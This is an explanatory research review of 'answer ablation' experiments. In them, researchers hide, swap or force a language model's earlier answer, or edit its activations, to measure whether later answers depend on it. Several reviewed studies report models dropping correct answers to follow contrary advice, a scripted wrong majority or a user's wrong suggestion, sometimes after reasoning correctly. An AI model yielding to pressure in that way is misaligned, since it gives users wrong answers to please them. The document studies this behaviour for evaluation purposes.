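# Answer ablation as a test of whether language models rely on their stated answers

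## What is edited and how the effect is measured

In an answer ablation, the experimenter removes or replaces an answer that a language model has given in a conversation, asks the next question, and measures how the model's later answers change. The aim is to find out whether the model relies on the answer already written down or works it out again from the question (recomputation). "Answer ablation" is a descriptive name. Researchers who run such experiments use their own labels, including "answer hidden", "forced answer", "conflicting chain" and "neutralization".

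Whether a model relies on its stated answers matters in practice when it makes many judgments in a row. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gives the examples of an assistant answering a series of questions, an agent evaluating the results of its own earlier decisions, and a grader scoring one item after another. If an early answer biases the later ones, a single mistake spreads, and the order of the questions affects the result.

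### How an answer becomes input

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. In symbols, the model computes p(aₜ | S, a₁ … aₜ₋₁), the probability of an answer's t-th token given the context S and the answer's earlier tokens.

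The context S includes the model's previous replies as tokens, like the user's messages, with markers showing whose turn is whose. Each reply therefore becomes part of the input for later ones. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts its study of long conversations from this feedback. If the model replied "b", an experimenter can change that letter in the context before running the model again. Experimenters can't do this with people, who remember what they said. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used this difference in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They recorded a model's first answer and its confidence, then asked the question again with neither in the context.

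### What a later answer could depend on

Suppose a model works through an arithmetic problem in writing, ends with "The answer is 24", and gives 24 again when asked a second time. It may have used the stated answer, which is that last line. It may have used the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its final answer, which can be enough to reach 24 without the last line. Or it may have used neither, because its activations (the numbers it computes internally at each token and layer) already favoured 24 from the question alone.

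An experimenter can separate the effect of the stated answer from that of the reasoning by deleting one and keeping the other. In *Recompute or Reuse?*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) had 16 vision-language models reason about one image, then showed them a similar image with a different correct answer while the old reasoning stayed in the text. Deleting the sentences that carried the old evidence moved the models' preference towards the new answer by 2.069 on average, on a log-probability scale. Deleting only the old final answer moved it by 0.074, so the stated answer added very little to the reasoning in that setting. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, found the opposite with small models and written solutions to school arithmetic, where the closing line mattered far more than the steps before it.

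Written reasoning is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) by editing the reasoning. They cut a model's chain of thought short after each sentence, asked for the final answer, and counted how often it matched the answer from the full chain. The chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions and more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Where the answer stayed the same, the reasoning was probably post-hoc, written after the conclusion was settled. Answer ablation is a similar test that edits the conclusion and may leave the reasoning unchanged.

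Deleting a stated answer does not delete everything the model had computed towards it. In the transformer networks that these models use, the activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so blanking out an answer leaves the question and the activations computed over it intact. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) read the activations at the last token before the reasoning began and, on most of their two-option tasks, could predict the answer that the model would eventually give. Prediction was weakest on logical deduction. Averaged over their five models, that was also the task on which writing out the reasoning raised accuracy most, though only by slightly more than on questions about sports.

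### The procedure

The studies differ in detail but share a core.

1. Ask the model a question and record its original answer.
2. Make copies of the conversation that differ only in the stated answer. One copy keeps the original; the others carry the edits.
3. Ask the same next question at the end of each copy, which may be the first question over again or a new one.
4. Compare the later answers from the edited copies with those from the unedited copy, and with a baseline run that shows what the model does when no answer is in the text.

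In a removal, the experimenter deletes the stated answer or puts an uninformative placeholder there. A swap puts in a different answer. With a forced answer the recording step drops out, because the experimenter writes the answer straight into the model's own turn and the model never gets to choose. The studies use these labels:

| Study | Its label | What changes in the text | Kind of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
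| Kumaran and colleagues | Answer Hidden | The letter of the first answer becomes "xx" | Removal |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Answer Wrong | A wrong answer stands where the original stood | Swap |
| Armstrong | Forced answer | "Yes" or "No" fills the model's first turn | Forced answer |
| Garcia | Format ablation | The closing answer line goes, or a neutral sentence replaces it | Removal |
| Garcia | Conflicting chain | The closing line gives a wrong answer after correct steps | Swap |
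| Li and colleagues | Neutralization | "Acknowledged" replaces whole earlier replies | Removal |
| Fan and colleagues | Answer-span removal | The final answer goes and the reasoning stays | Removal |

Papers can use the word "forced" to mean different things. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026), researchers get a "forced" answer by stopping the model's reasoning early and demanding a result, but the model still chooses the answer.

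Changing only the answer is not trivial. Armstrong comes closest, having checked that the two conversations in every pair differ in exactly one token, the Yes or the No, so any difference in what the model then computes must start there. When Kumaran and colleagues hide an answer, they also change the next message to tell the model that "xx" has replaced its original answer. This is honest towards the model, but the conditions then differ in two ways.

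The wording of a placeholder can itself affect the model's answer. Garcia at first replaced the closing answer line with "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." One model with 7 billion parameters then gave its answer with the sign reversed in 94 of 100 cases, and its accuracy fell to 6%. Its accuracy was 27% with a blander sentence ("The calculation above gives the result.") and 61% with the original line. A researcher who ran only the first version could have mistaken the drop for heavy reliance on the stated answer, when the placeholder caused much of it. A short placeholder also shortens the conversation, which may also affect the result. Li and colleagues controlled for this by repeating "Acknowledged" until the placeholder was as long as the reply it replaced.

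### Editing text and editing activations

All the edits so far change the model's input. A researcher can also leave the text alone and change the activations while the model runs. Armstrong does both on the same conversations. He changes the first answer in the text from No to Yes and measures the shift in the second answer, which he calls the coupling. In a separate test, he leaves the text unchanged and replaces one component of the model's internal state with an average value. Unlike this report, his paper uses the word "ablation" only for the activation edit.

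Cox and colleagues add to the activations instead of overwriting them. They take the average activations from questions where the model's final answer was yes, subtract the average from those where it was no, and add a multiple of the difference at every token after the prompt. A large enough addition in any direction damages a model, so they repeated the edit with random directions of the same length as a baseline. The random directions also flipped answers, at rates that levelled off around one half, about what guessing would produce on a two-option question. The direction derived from the answers flipped more answers than the random directions did.

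A text edit produces ordinary input, because the model could have said "No" in a real conversation. A strong activation edit can put the model into a state that no text would produce. As Cox and colleagues increased the strength of their edits, a growing share of the output contained no readable answer. The advantage of an activation edit is that it can change an answer the model has computed but not written.

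### Three measures

The **change rate** is the share of trials in which the later answer differs from the model's original answer. Kumaran and colleagues call it the change of mind rate, and compare the later answer with the original whether or not the original is still visible.

The **follow rate**, which Garcia calls the followed-wrong rate, is the share of trials in which the later answer agrees with the swapped-in one. It is stricter than the change rate, since a model can abandon its answer without adopting the substitute. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* tests a small model at 90 points where it already had the right answer to a mathematics problem, by inserting a sentence that claims an error and names a wrong result. The model then gave that wrong result in 64.4% of cases and the right one in 32.2%. The change rate was therefore 67.8%, and nearly every changed answer matched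 the inserted one. In contrast, *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) replaced words from the correct option, wherever they appeared in a rationale, with words from an incorrect one. Accuracy dropped, but the model chose that incorrect option only about 6–8% of the time, so the edit mostly disrupted the reasoning without steering the model to the substitute.

The **log-odds** of two answers are the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. For Yes and No:

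log-odds = ln( p(Yes) / p(No) )

Log-odds of zero mean that the two answers are equally likely, and a positive value favours Yes. Researchers read the model's probabilities at the point where the answer is due and measure the shift in log-odds between two versions of the text. Armstrong adds up the probabilities of each word's variants, with and without a capital or a leading space, before taking the ratio. For answers several tokens long, Fan and colleagues average the log-probability over the tokens of each answer and subtract one average from the other. For one-token answers, this difference equals the log-odds.

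An example with invented numbers shows how the measures fit together. A model answers A to a set of multiple-choice questions, and the experimenter asks each question again under different conditions:

| Condition (invented data) | Later answer A | Later answer B | Another answer | Change rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited: "A" is shown | 92% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| Removal: no answer is shown | 70% | 15% | 15% | 30% |
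| Swap: "B" is shown | 50% | 40% | 10% | 50% |

The follow rate under the swap is 40%, but the model picks B in 15% of trials even when no answer is shown, so only 25 percentage points are due to showing B. Compared with the unedited run, the rate of B rises by 37 points, which combines the effects of removing A (12 points) and showing B (25 points). Researchers can't separate these effects with only an unedited run and a swap.

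Suppose the second question is a yes/no question, again with invented numbers. The probability of a second Yes is 0.8 after a first Yes and 0.5 after a first No. The log-odds of a second Yes are then ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 after a first Yes and ln(0.5/0.5) = 0 after a first No, a shift of about 1.39.

Log-odds can reveal effects that a count of answers misses. If the probability of Yes rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise by about 2.3, more than in the example just given, but fewer than one answer in a hundred would change. So a large shift in log-odds may not change the answers enough for a user to notice.

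The two kinds of measure can also conflict. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) examines cases in which a model under pressure from a user reasons to the correct option but then writes a wrong one. In 83.8% of those cases, the correct letter was still the most probable just before the model wrote its answer letter. Reading a probability at a single point therefore cannot fully replace letting the model write its answer.

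### Why a baseline is necessary

Models usually choose tokens partly by chance. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always takes the most probable token. Suppose a model answers A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and its earlier answer has no influence. Two runs will give different answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). A 42% change rate after the earlier answer is removed would therefore be no evidence that the model relied on it.

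Kumaran and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, so they needed a control for this noise. In their control condition, the first answer is hidden and the follow-up message offers no new information. They attribute any change in this condition to sampling and to the model's sensitivity to small differences in the prompt.

Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate variation between runs. Li and colleagues ran each of 60 edits to single replies three times at temperature zero, and only 43 edits fell in the same class (better, worse or no change) every time. They had picked the edits with the largest effects on the first run, which favours effects that were large by chance, so the figure may overstate how unstable their edits are in general. Still, a difference between one edited run and one unedited run may be only noise.

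A baseline without any earlier answer or reasoning also shows whether the model needs the text. In Garcia's main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model got 97% of the arithmetic problems right when given a complete solution and 6% when given only the question, so it must have been getting the answer from the text. On the easier of two sets of school science questions, the model that Lanham and colleagues tested scored 96% with or without its reasoning. Editing that reasoning could leave every answer unchanged because the model can work out the answer again from the question alone.

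## Hiding or replacing a first answer before asking the same question again

In the simplest answer ablation, researchers ask a model the same question twice and hide or replace its first answer in between. Kumaran and colleagues did this with questions about the latitude of cities. In one, the model chose between 16.8 and 25.3 as the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The researchers made each wrong option by adding or subtracting half of the true latitude, aiming for a model to get about three in four questions right. This difficulty helps because a model with high confidence in an answer will probably repeat it whatever the text shows.

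In the second turn, the model reads the question again, followed by its own reply and a new message from the user. The reply contains either the letter the model chose or "xx". The new message describes a second language model, gives its accuracy as between 50% and 100%, reports its answer, and allows the first model to change its own answer. The researchers invented this second model and made its answer agree with the first answer, contradict it, or read "xx", which amounts to no advice. Two versions of the reply, three kinds of advice and six levels of accuracy make 36 conditions. The main model, Gemma 3 12B (an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters), answered 2,000 questions in each.

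### Measuring confidence without asking for it

Kumaran and colleagues take the model's confidence from its logits, the raw scores it computes for each possible next token. They read the scores for "a" and "b" right after the words "My answer is:" and convert them into probabilities:

confidence in a = exp(xₐ/τ) / (exp(xₐ/τ) + exp(x_b/τ))

Here xₐ and x_b are the two scores, and τ is a temperature the researchers choose to match confidence to accuracy as closely as possible. In a well-calibrated model, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. On 40,000 separate questions, the best τ for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3, which still left an average gap of 9 percentage points between confidence and accuracy.

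The correction is large. If the score for "a" is 3.3 higher than for "b", it lowers the probability of "a" from 96% (unadjusted, τ = 1) to a calibrated confidence of 73%. The model still samples its answers at a temperature of 1, so it would pick "a" in 96% of runs, and two independent runs would disagree about 7% of the time. Sampling alone would therefore make the answers vary far less than a calibrated confidence of 73% suggests.

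This measurement adds nothing to the conversation, so the researchers can compare the model's confidence in its first choice before and after, even when the model can't see that choice.

When comparing studies, it matters whether confidence was measured from log-probabilities or stated by the model. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that log-probabilities track whether an answer is correct, while the model's stated confidence is closer to its readiness to commit to the answer.

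### What changed when the answer disappeared

Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to favour an option more once they have chosen it.

These averages combine trials with contrary advice, agreeing advice and no advice, and the rates differ widely among them. When its first answer was visible, the model changed it in 39.2% of trials with contrary advice. It never changed its answer after agreeing advice or in the 12,000 trials without advice, so the average is 13.1%. When the answer was hidden, the model changed 85.0% of answers after contrary advice and almost none after agreeing advice. The average of 32.5% implies that it changed about 12% without advice. The paper calls the comparison without advice the purest form of the bias,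 and there the rates are roughly 0% and 12%. The rest of the 19-point gap comes from how the model responds to contrary advice.

When the first answer was hidden and the model received no advice, the rate at which it changed its answer fell almost linearly as its initial confidence rose. One would expect this if the model works the answer out again and is less consistent where it was unsure. When the first answer was visible, the model kept even its least confident choices.

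Three other models showed the same bias. The table gives the change rates under contrary advice separately, because they differ most between models.

| Model | Rise in change rate when hidden, all advice types | Contrary advice, answer shown | Contrary advice, answer hidden | Gain in confidence when shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 39.2% | 85.0% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 39.2% | 73.8% | 0.20 |
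| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 83.8% | 87.9% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 36.2% | 81.8% | not available |

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, behaved differently from the other models. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden and 0.7% when they were visible, a bigger gap than Gemma's. Under contrary advice, it changed its answers about as often whether they were hidden or visible. The results for o1-preview, OpenAI's early reasoning model, come from only 150 questions per condition. Both models needed a harder version of the task because GPT-4o got 93% of the original questions right.

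A fifth model, DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter chat model, performed near chance on latitudes, so the researchers gave it a division task instead. On that task, it changed its answer more often after agreement (47.2%) than after contradiction (33.7%). They took this as a sign that it couldn't follow the advice and did not analyse it further.

Why was contrary advice so effective on a hidden answer? Kumaran and colleagues compared the model with an ideal observer that follows Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 80% confident and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees. The ideal new confidence is

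0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.63

so it should keep its answer. Gemma 3 12B, at that stated accuracy, kept a hidden answer more often than not only if its first confidence was above 0.96. Advice with 50% accuracy is a coin toss and should change nothing, yet the model usually gave up hidden answers with a first confidence below 0.77. Contrary advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule prescribes, and agreeing advice 1.1 times as far. So removing the stated answer does more than let the model recompute. It also leaves the model exposed to whatever other answer is in the text.

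The researchers then tested whether the bias arises because a model has to retrieve real latitudes from its weights and might favor text in the prompt over what it retrieves. They invented cities with four-letter names and put all 400 latitudes into the prompt, so the model didn't have to recall them. The model changed 17.2% of visible answers and 33.2% of hidden ones, so most of the bias remained. The paper is inconsistent about whether the bias shrank. The main text reports no significant difference from the original bias, but a figure caption reports that the bias was significantly lower.

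The effect also appears outside geography. The researchers converted SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, to a four-option format. In a regression on the results, a visible answer multiplied the odds corresponding to the model's confidence by about four. The same fitted regression closely predicted the model's behaviour on school mathematics problems.

### Showing a wrong answer instead

A model that sees its first answer and repeats it might be copying the letter without using the question. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues used a task the model always gets right, picking the even number out of two two-digit numbers. The "Answer Wrong" condition was the only one in the study that actually replaced the model's answer. In it, they showed the model the wrong number as its first answer.

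The model changed the visible answer in 74.5% of trials where that answer was wrong and in 8.8% of trials where it was right. These rates would have been similar if the model had only been copying the visible answer, so its answers also depended on the question.

The same numbers also show considerable reliance on the stated answer. There were only two options, so whenever the model didn't abandon the swapped-in wrong answer, it chose that answer. This happened in 25.5% of trials, on a task the model does perfectly on its own. When the correct answer was visible, the model ended up wrong in 8.8% of trials. Both figures average over the three kinds of advice, so advice favoured the wrong option equally often in both conditions. Swapping the stated answer therefore added about 17 percentage points of errors.

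That may well be a low estimate for harder questions. The researchers picked an easy task to guarantee that the swapped-in answer was wrong, and a model that can easily check an answer does not need to rely on it much. They did not swap answers to the latitude questions, where the model is often unsure.

### Whose answer it is

A visible answer might affect the second answer simply because it is visible, or because the model treats it as its own. Kumaran and colleagues repeated the latitude experiment with one change. They told the model that the original answer came from another language model of similar size and unknown accuracy. The bias disappeared, with no significant difference between the change rates for hidden answers (31.3%) and visible ones (33.2%).

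Compared with the main experiment, the rate for hidden answers barely changed, while the rate for visible answers rose from 13.1% to 33.2%. Showing the letter was not enough to make the model keep that answer, so the description of where the letter came from must matter. The researchers conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself.

The control is evidence that the effect depends on the answer being the model's own, not just on its being visible. But the relabelled message also describes the first source's accuracy as "unknown" right before it gives an exact accuracy for the adviser, so the model may have ignored the first source because the adviser looked more informative. Ignoring it completely is also strange, because a similar model's answer is a second opinion and Bayes' rule would give it some weight. The averages could also hide opposite effects under different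 kinds of advice.

A cleaner test keeps the answer's wording the same and changes only whose turn it appears in. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026), six open models saw a multiple-choice question with one proposed answer, either in the model's own turn or in the user's, and rated how likely it was to be correct. All six were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. The average gain was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the researchers read the probability of "true", and 0.27 when the models chose a phrase such as "very high". The gain varied a lot, and was only 0.015 for Llama 3.1 70B when it stated its confidence as a percentage. The models rated all four options, including ones they would not have chosen, so the position in the conversation was enough to produce the effect. However, the test measures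 confidence, and a model can be more confident in its answers without keeping them more often.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found no such advantage for a model's own words. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B its earlier reasoning and answer, presented either as its own previous turn or as another participant's solution, followed by a note that named a wrong option. When the earlier answer was correct, seeing it removed most of the harm from a note that only named the wrong option, and about half of the harm from a note that also gave a false argument. Both effects held whether the text was attributed to the model or to the other participant.

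The difference may come from how much text the models saw. A single letter gives a model no reasoning to check, so the model may rely only on where the letter came from. A worked solution contains an argument that the model can use whoever wrote it. This is only a possible explanation, because the studies also used different models, questions and wording.

Repeating an earlier answer can also make mistakes harder to correct. In Ni's experiment, a note giving only the correct answer fixed 80% of wrong first answers when the model saw no earlier turn, but 23% after the model had reread its wrong solution.

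### Whether the two prompts are comparable

The two prompts in the latitude experiment differ in more than the notice that "xx" has replaced the answer. The message in the visible condition points to the answer and calls it the model's original one. Both messages then say that the model can change its original answer, which is odd in the hidden condition because the model can't know what would count as a change.

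Kumaran and colleagues use the hidden condition without advice as their baseline. This works for measuring the effects of advice, but not the effect of seeing the answer, because the baseline is one of the two conditions being compared. If the notice in the hidden condition disrupts the model, they count this as a benefit of seeing the answer.

The confidence data allow a partial check. With no advice there is no new information, so the ideal confidence in the second turn equals the confidence in the first. The paper reports the average departure from that ideal:

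| Model, no advice | Answer hidden | Answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.001 | +0.210 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.079 | +0.144 |
| GPT-4o | −0.154 | +0.136 |

For Gemma 3 12B, the baseline largely resolves the objection. The notice and the placeholder did not change its average confidence, so the whole confidence gap comes from the visible answer, although rises on some questions could have cancelled out falls on others. Hiding GPT-4o's answer lowered its confidence by 0.154 for no good reason, which accounts for just over half of the 0.29 gap between its two conditions. Its 35.2% change rate for hidden answers is therefore partly an effect of the prompt. Gemma 3 27B falls between these two models.

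The experiment with the relabelled answer gives some further evidence that "xx" alone didn't cause the changes in Gemma 3 12B's answers. If it had, hidden answers should have changed more often than visible ones in that experiment too, and they didn't. The paper has no condition that hides the answer without a notice, or that keeps the answer and adds an unrelated notice, either of which would settle the question more directly.

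Ni deals with a similar problem by running every version of the conversation twice, with and without the advice. The first run minus the second gives the effect of the advice in that version, and only these effects are compared:

protection = (error with advice − error without advice), earlier answer absent − the same difference, earlier answer present

The same subtraction can be applied to the change rates in the latitude results. For Gemma 3 12B, contrary advice raises the change rate by 39 points when the answer is visible and about 72 when it is hidden, so a visible answer does protect against advice. For GPT-4o, the increase is 83 points when the answer is visible and 53 when it is hidden, which reverses the apparent protection, although the hidden rate was already close to its ceiling. GPT-4o's bias is almost entirely a tendency to keep an answer that nobody has challenged.

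In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) hid newer models' answers without such a notice. A model first completes a factual statement alone, such as one about the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is. Three scripted participants then all give the same wrong answer, and a moderator asks the model to complete the statement again. Qwen3.5-4B joined the majority on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer, and on 89% when "(answer submitted)" replaced that answer. This effect is far larger than in any model Kumaran and colleagues tested, but it is an extreme case. Ni summarises the study's effect as nearly doubling how often a model gives in. Llama-3.1-8B already gave in on 90% of questions with its answer in view, so hiding the answer could hardly have raised the rate.

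Ni and Zou also looked for the unstated middle step, here Spain, in the activations at the point where the second answer begins. They measured how often it was among the 100 words the model was closest to producing, and subtracted the same rate for an unrelated entity. With the first answer hidden, the difference was still between 0.25 and 0.43 for models that had joined the majority. These models could not have worked back to Spain from a hidden answer, so they must have recomputed it from the question, even though they then gave the majority's answer.

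### Putting an answer into the user's message

In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) leaves the model's first answer in place and varies the user's next message. In each message, the user asks again, agrees, or says that the answer is wrong, and may also name an answer. Qwen2.5-7B first answered 200 trivia questions and got 119 right. The table shows how many answers each kind of message changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

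| The user's second message | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Correct answers lost (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, names no other | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer, no criticism | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong, states the correct one | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer, no criticism | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong, states a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

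The model corrects itself when the message contains the correct answer, with or without criticism. A wrong answer stated plainly reduces accuracy more than the same kind of answer presented with a challenge. The pattern was similar across models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Naming the correct answer fixed 48 to 116 of 200 answers, depending on the model and the questions, while asking again fixed 0 to 11. Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B mostly copied the user's wording exactly.

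The stance changes the model's answers, but doesn't steer them towards any particular one. When told "I think that's wrong" without being offered an alternative, the model lost 71 of its 119 correct answers. Tran's summary, that the string changes the answer and the stance does not, is therefore too strong in its second half. The table is also exploratory. Both hypotheses Tran had registered in advance for the pilot study failed to meet their criteria, and the work on answer strings grew out of what the data showed instead.

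The results fit well with those of Kumaran and colleagues. In both studies, a model mostly repeats the answer it can see when there is no rival answer. A rival answer in a later message often displaces it, even when the first answer was right. A stated answer therefore has limited influence on the model, and that influence depends on what else is in the text. The rival answer's position also matters. On questions that Qwen3.5-27B otherwise almost never missed, Ni found that a bare wrong answer led to an error rate of 10.9% when placed in the system message at the start of the prompt, and 21.7% when placed just before the model had to answer.

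Tran also tried removing the conversation entirely. For the 81 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong twice, asking only the original question in a fresh chat repaired none of the errors, while stating the correct answer repaired 75–95%, depending on the phrasing. This does not by itself show that the errors come from the question and don't depend on the stated answer. Tran always took the most probable token, so a fresh chat should give nearly the same first answer as before, and these questions were chosen because the model had answered them wrong. In a preregistered repeat with 230 such errors, a fresh chat repaired 5%. Sampling several answers in each fresh chat, as the latitude experiment does at a temperature of 1, would show how consistently the model repeats an error when the chat contains no earlier answer.

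## Fixing a yes or no and asking a different question

In the latitude experiments, the model answered the same question twice. A stated answer could also affect the model's judgment on a different question. Armstrong measures this by writing Yes or No into the model's first turn and then asking something else about the same subject. For example, "Is chess a sport?" might be followed by "Is chess mainly a hobby?"

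Survey researchers have found similar effects in people. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) describes a 1997 Gallup poll about whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. 50% of respondents said Clinton was when the pollsters asked about him first, and 57% did when they asked about Gore first. For Gore, the figures were 68% when he came first and 60% when he came second. A poll like this can't separate the effect of the earlier question from the effect of the earlier answer, because respondents choose their own answers. With a language model, an experimenter can keep the earlier question and change only the answer.

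### The questions and the coupling

Armstrong uses 120 entities: 30 activities, 30 foods, 30 animals and 30 social groups, such as lawyers or nurses. Every entity in a domain gets the same six yes/no questions. For activities, the questions are whether the activity is a sport, a game, physically demanding, an art form, mainly a hobby, or dangerous. The six questions form 30 ordered pairs per entity, or 3,600 pairs in total.

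He tests 22 open-weight models from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nineteen are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them further to follow instructions and act as assistants. The other three are base models without this training.

The conversation starts with a system prompt, which has the model play an adult picked at random for an opinion survey and limits each reply to one word. Then come the first question, the forced answer and the second question. Armstrong reads the log-odds of Yes for the second answer, written ℓ, and computes the coupling:

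κ(q₁, q₂) = ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = Yes) − ℓ(q₂ | a₁ = No)

Here q₁ and q₂ are the two questions and a₁ is the forced answer. The chess pair might give these results:

| Forced answer to "Is chess a sport?" (invented data) | Probability of Yes to "Is chess mainly a hobby?" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | −0.847 |
| No | 60% | 0.405 |

The coupling is −0.847 − 0.405 ≈ −1.25. It is negative because calling chess a sport makes the model less likely to call it a hobby. A positive coupling would mean that a first Yes makes a second Yes more likely. Asking about the hobby first gives a separate pair with its own coupling.

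### How much the answers change

In 21 of the 22 models, switching the forced answer changed the probability of a second Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points on average. In Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest Qwen3 model, the average change was 71 points. The median across all 22 models was about 9 points.

In 15 of the 19 instruction-tuned models, the stated answer more often than not pushed the second answer the other way. Fewer than half of the pairs in these models had positive coupling, meaning that a Yes to the first question made a Yes to the second more likely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share was 19%. The three base models had positive coupling on 63% to 93% of pairs.

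Many of these shifts would not change the answer a user sees. When Armstrong asked the instruction-tuned models the second question on its own, they gave their preferred answer a probability of at least 99% in about two thirds of cases. Even a large shift in log-odds often leaves the answer the same when the probability starts that high.

Kang ran a very similar experiment and found the same problem. Kang gave 18 pairs of questions, many from historical polls, to Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and also forced each possible first answer. In 17 of the pairs, more than half of the measured probabilities were above 99% for one answer. Armstrong tested this model too, and it was at least 99% confident on 88% of his pairs.

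High confidence doesn't rule out large effects, though. In one of Kang's pairs, when one question came first, the model answered yes to both questions 39% of the time and no to both 61% of the time. With the order reversed, it always answered no to both. Kang had the model answer with A or B and swapped which letter stood for which option, so these figures are averages over the two labelings. For 8 of the 13 pairs with letter labels, swapping the letters changed at least one of Kang's two measures of order dependence by more than 0.3.

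Armstrong can't swap the meanings of Yes and No in this way. Instead, he averages over two system prompts that list the words in opposite orders, and he repeats part of the study with True and False. The averaging controls for the order of the words, but a model could still favor one of them overall.

### The difference a Yes makes inside the model

Armstrong then looks for the stated answer in the activations. At each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. Attention heads within each layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Since the two conversations differ only in the answer token, attention must carry any effect of that token to the point where the model gives its second answer.

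For each question q, he runs the model up to the forced answer, once with Yes and once with No, and subtracts the activations at the answer token:

d_q(l) = h_l(Yes; q) − h_l(No; q)

Here h_l is the residual stream after layer l. Armstrong calls the difference d_q the commitment direction. The name can mislead, because the model did not choose the answer. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) instead uses "commitment" to mean a preference that has become stable before the model writes its answer.

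The second question is not in the text yet, so each commitment direction depends on one question only. Armstrong computes the directions for "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" separately and compares them by their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If Yes has a similar effect on the activations after both questions, the similarity is high.

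Coupling tended to be higher when the two directions were more similar. The rank correlation, which compares only the order of the pairs, ranged from 0.43 in Qwen3-0.6B to 0.85 in Llama-3.1-70B and was generally higher in larger models. Similar wording could produce such a correlation, so Armstrong controlled for the similarity of the questions' text and of the model's activations before the answer. This lowered the correlations to between 0.27 and 0.68.

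At the model's input, the difference between Yes and No is the same for every question, so it can't predict anything there. The correlation starts near zero and rises through the first half of the layers, so the useful information must come from how the model combines the answer with the question. In 10 of 12 models with random weights, the correlation stayed below 0.13 in absolute value.

These correlations have limits as predictions:

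- Armstrong chose the layer on one half of the entities and tested on the other half, but both halves use the same 24 question templates. The test therefore shows that the pattern holds for new activities or foods, and leaves open whether it holds for new kinds of question.
- Cosine similarity is the same in both orders, so it can't explain why the coupling from sport to hobby might differ from the coupling from hobby to sport.
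- A rank correlation does not show at what similarity the coupling turns from negative to positive. The paper's claim that similarity predicts the sign of the coupling is therefore stronger than this measure supports.

### Removing one shared direction

To test whether the coupling depends on these directions, Armstrong averages them over many questions and scales the average to length 1. He then removes this shared direction, g, from the activations. For a direction u of length 1, the edit is:

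h ← h − ((h · u) − m) u

The product h · u measures how far the activations h extend along u. The edit replaces that amount with a fixed value m and leaves everything perpendicular to u unchanged. For example, if h = (5, 2), u = (1, 0) and m = 1, the edit changes h to (1, 2). Two conversations whose activations differed only in the first number would then have identical activations. Armstrong sets m to the average of h · u over passages of ordinary text.

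To decide where to make the edit, he adds d_q at the answer token of the No conversation, one layer at a time. In early layers, this turns the No into a Yes for all later computation and reproduces the full coupling. In late layers, it has little effect because the later tokens have already incorporated the No. He removes g at every token in all the layers in between.

Armstrong reports that removing g left between −3% and 15% of the coupling in the 19 instruction-tuned models, while removing a random direction left between 75% and 106%. When he split the pairs by the model's confidence in the second answer, removing g left at most 17% for any model at any confidence level, and 6% on average. The result therefore also holds for the less certain answers, which a shift in log-odds is more likely to change.

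The share is the slope of a line fitted through the couplings before and after the edit. A slope near zero means the remaining coupling no longer follows the original pattern, but some pairs may still be coupled.

The random direction controls for damage, as in the experiments by Cox and colleagues. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, removing a fitted direction cut the number of "derailed" responses from 44 to 14 out of 100 over two runs. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most responses but preserved the behaviour, so a change in the text alone could not explain the drop.

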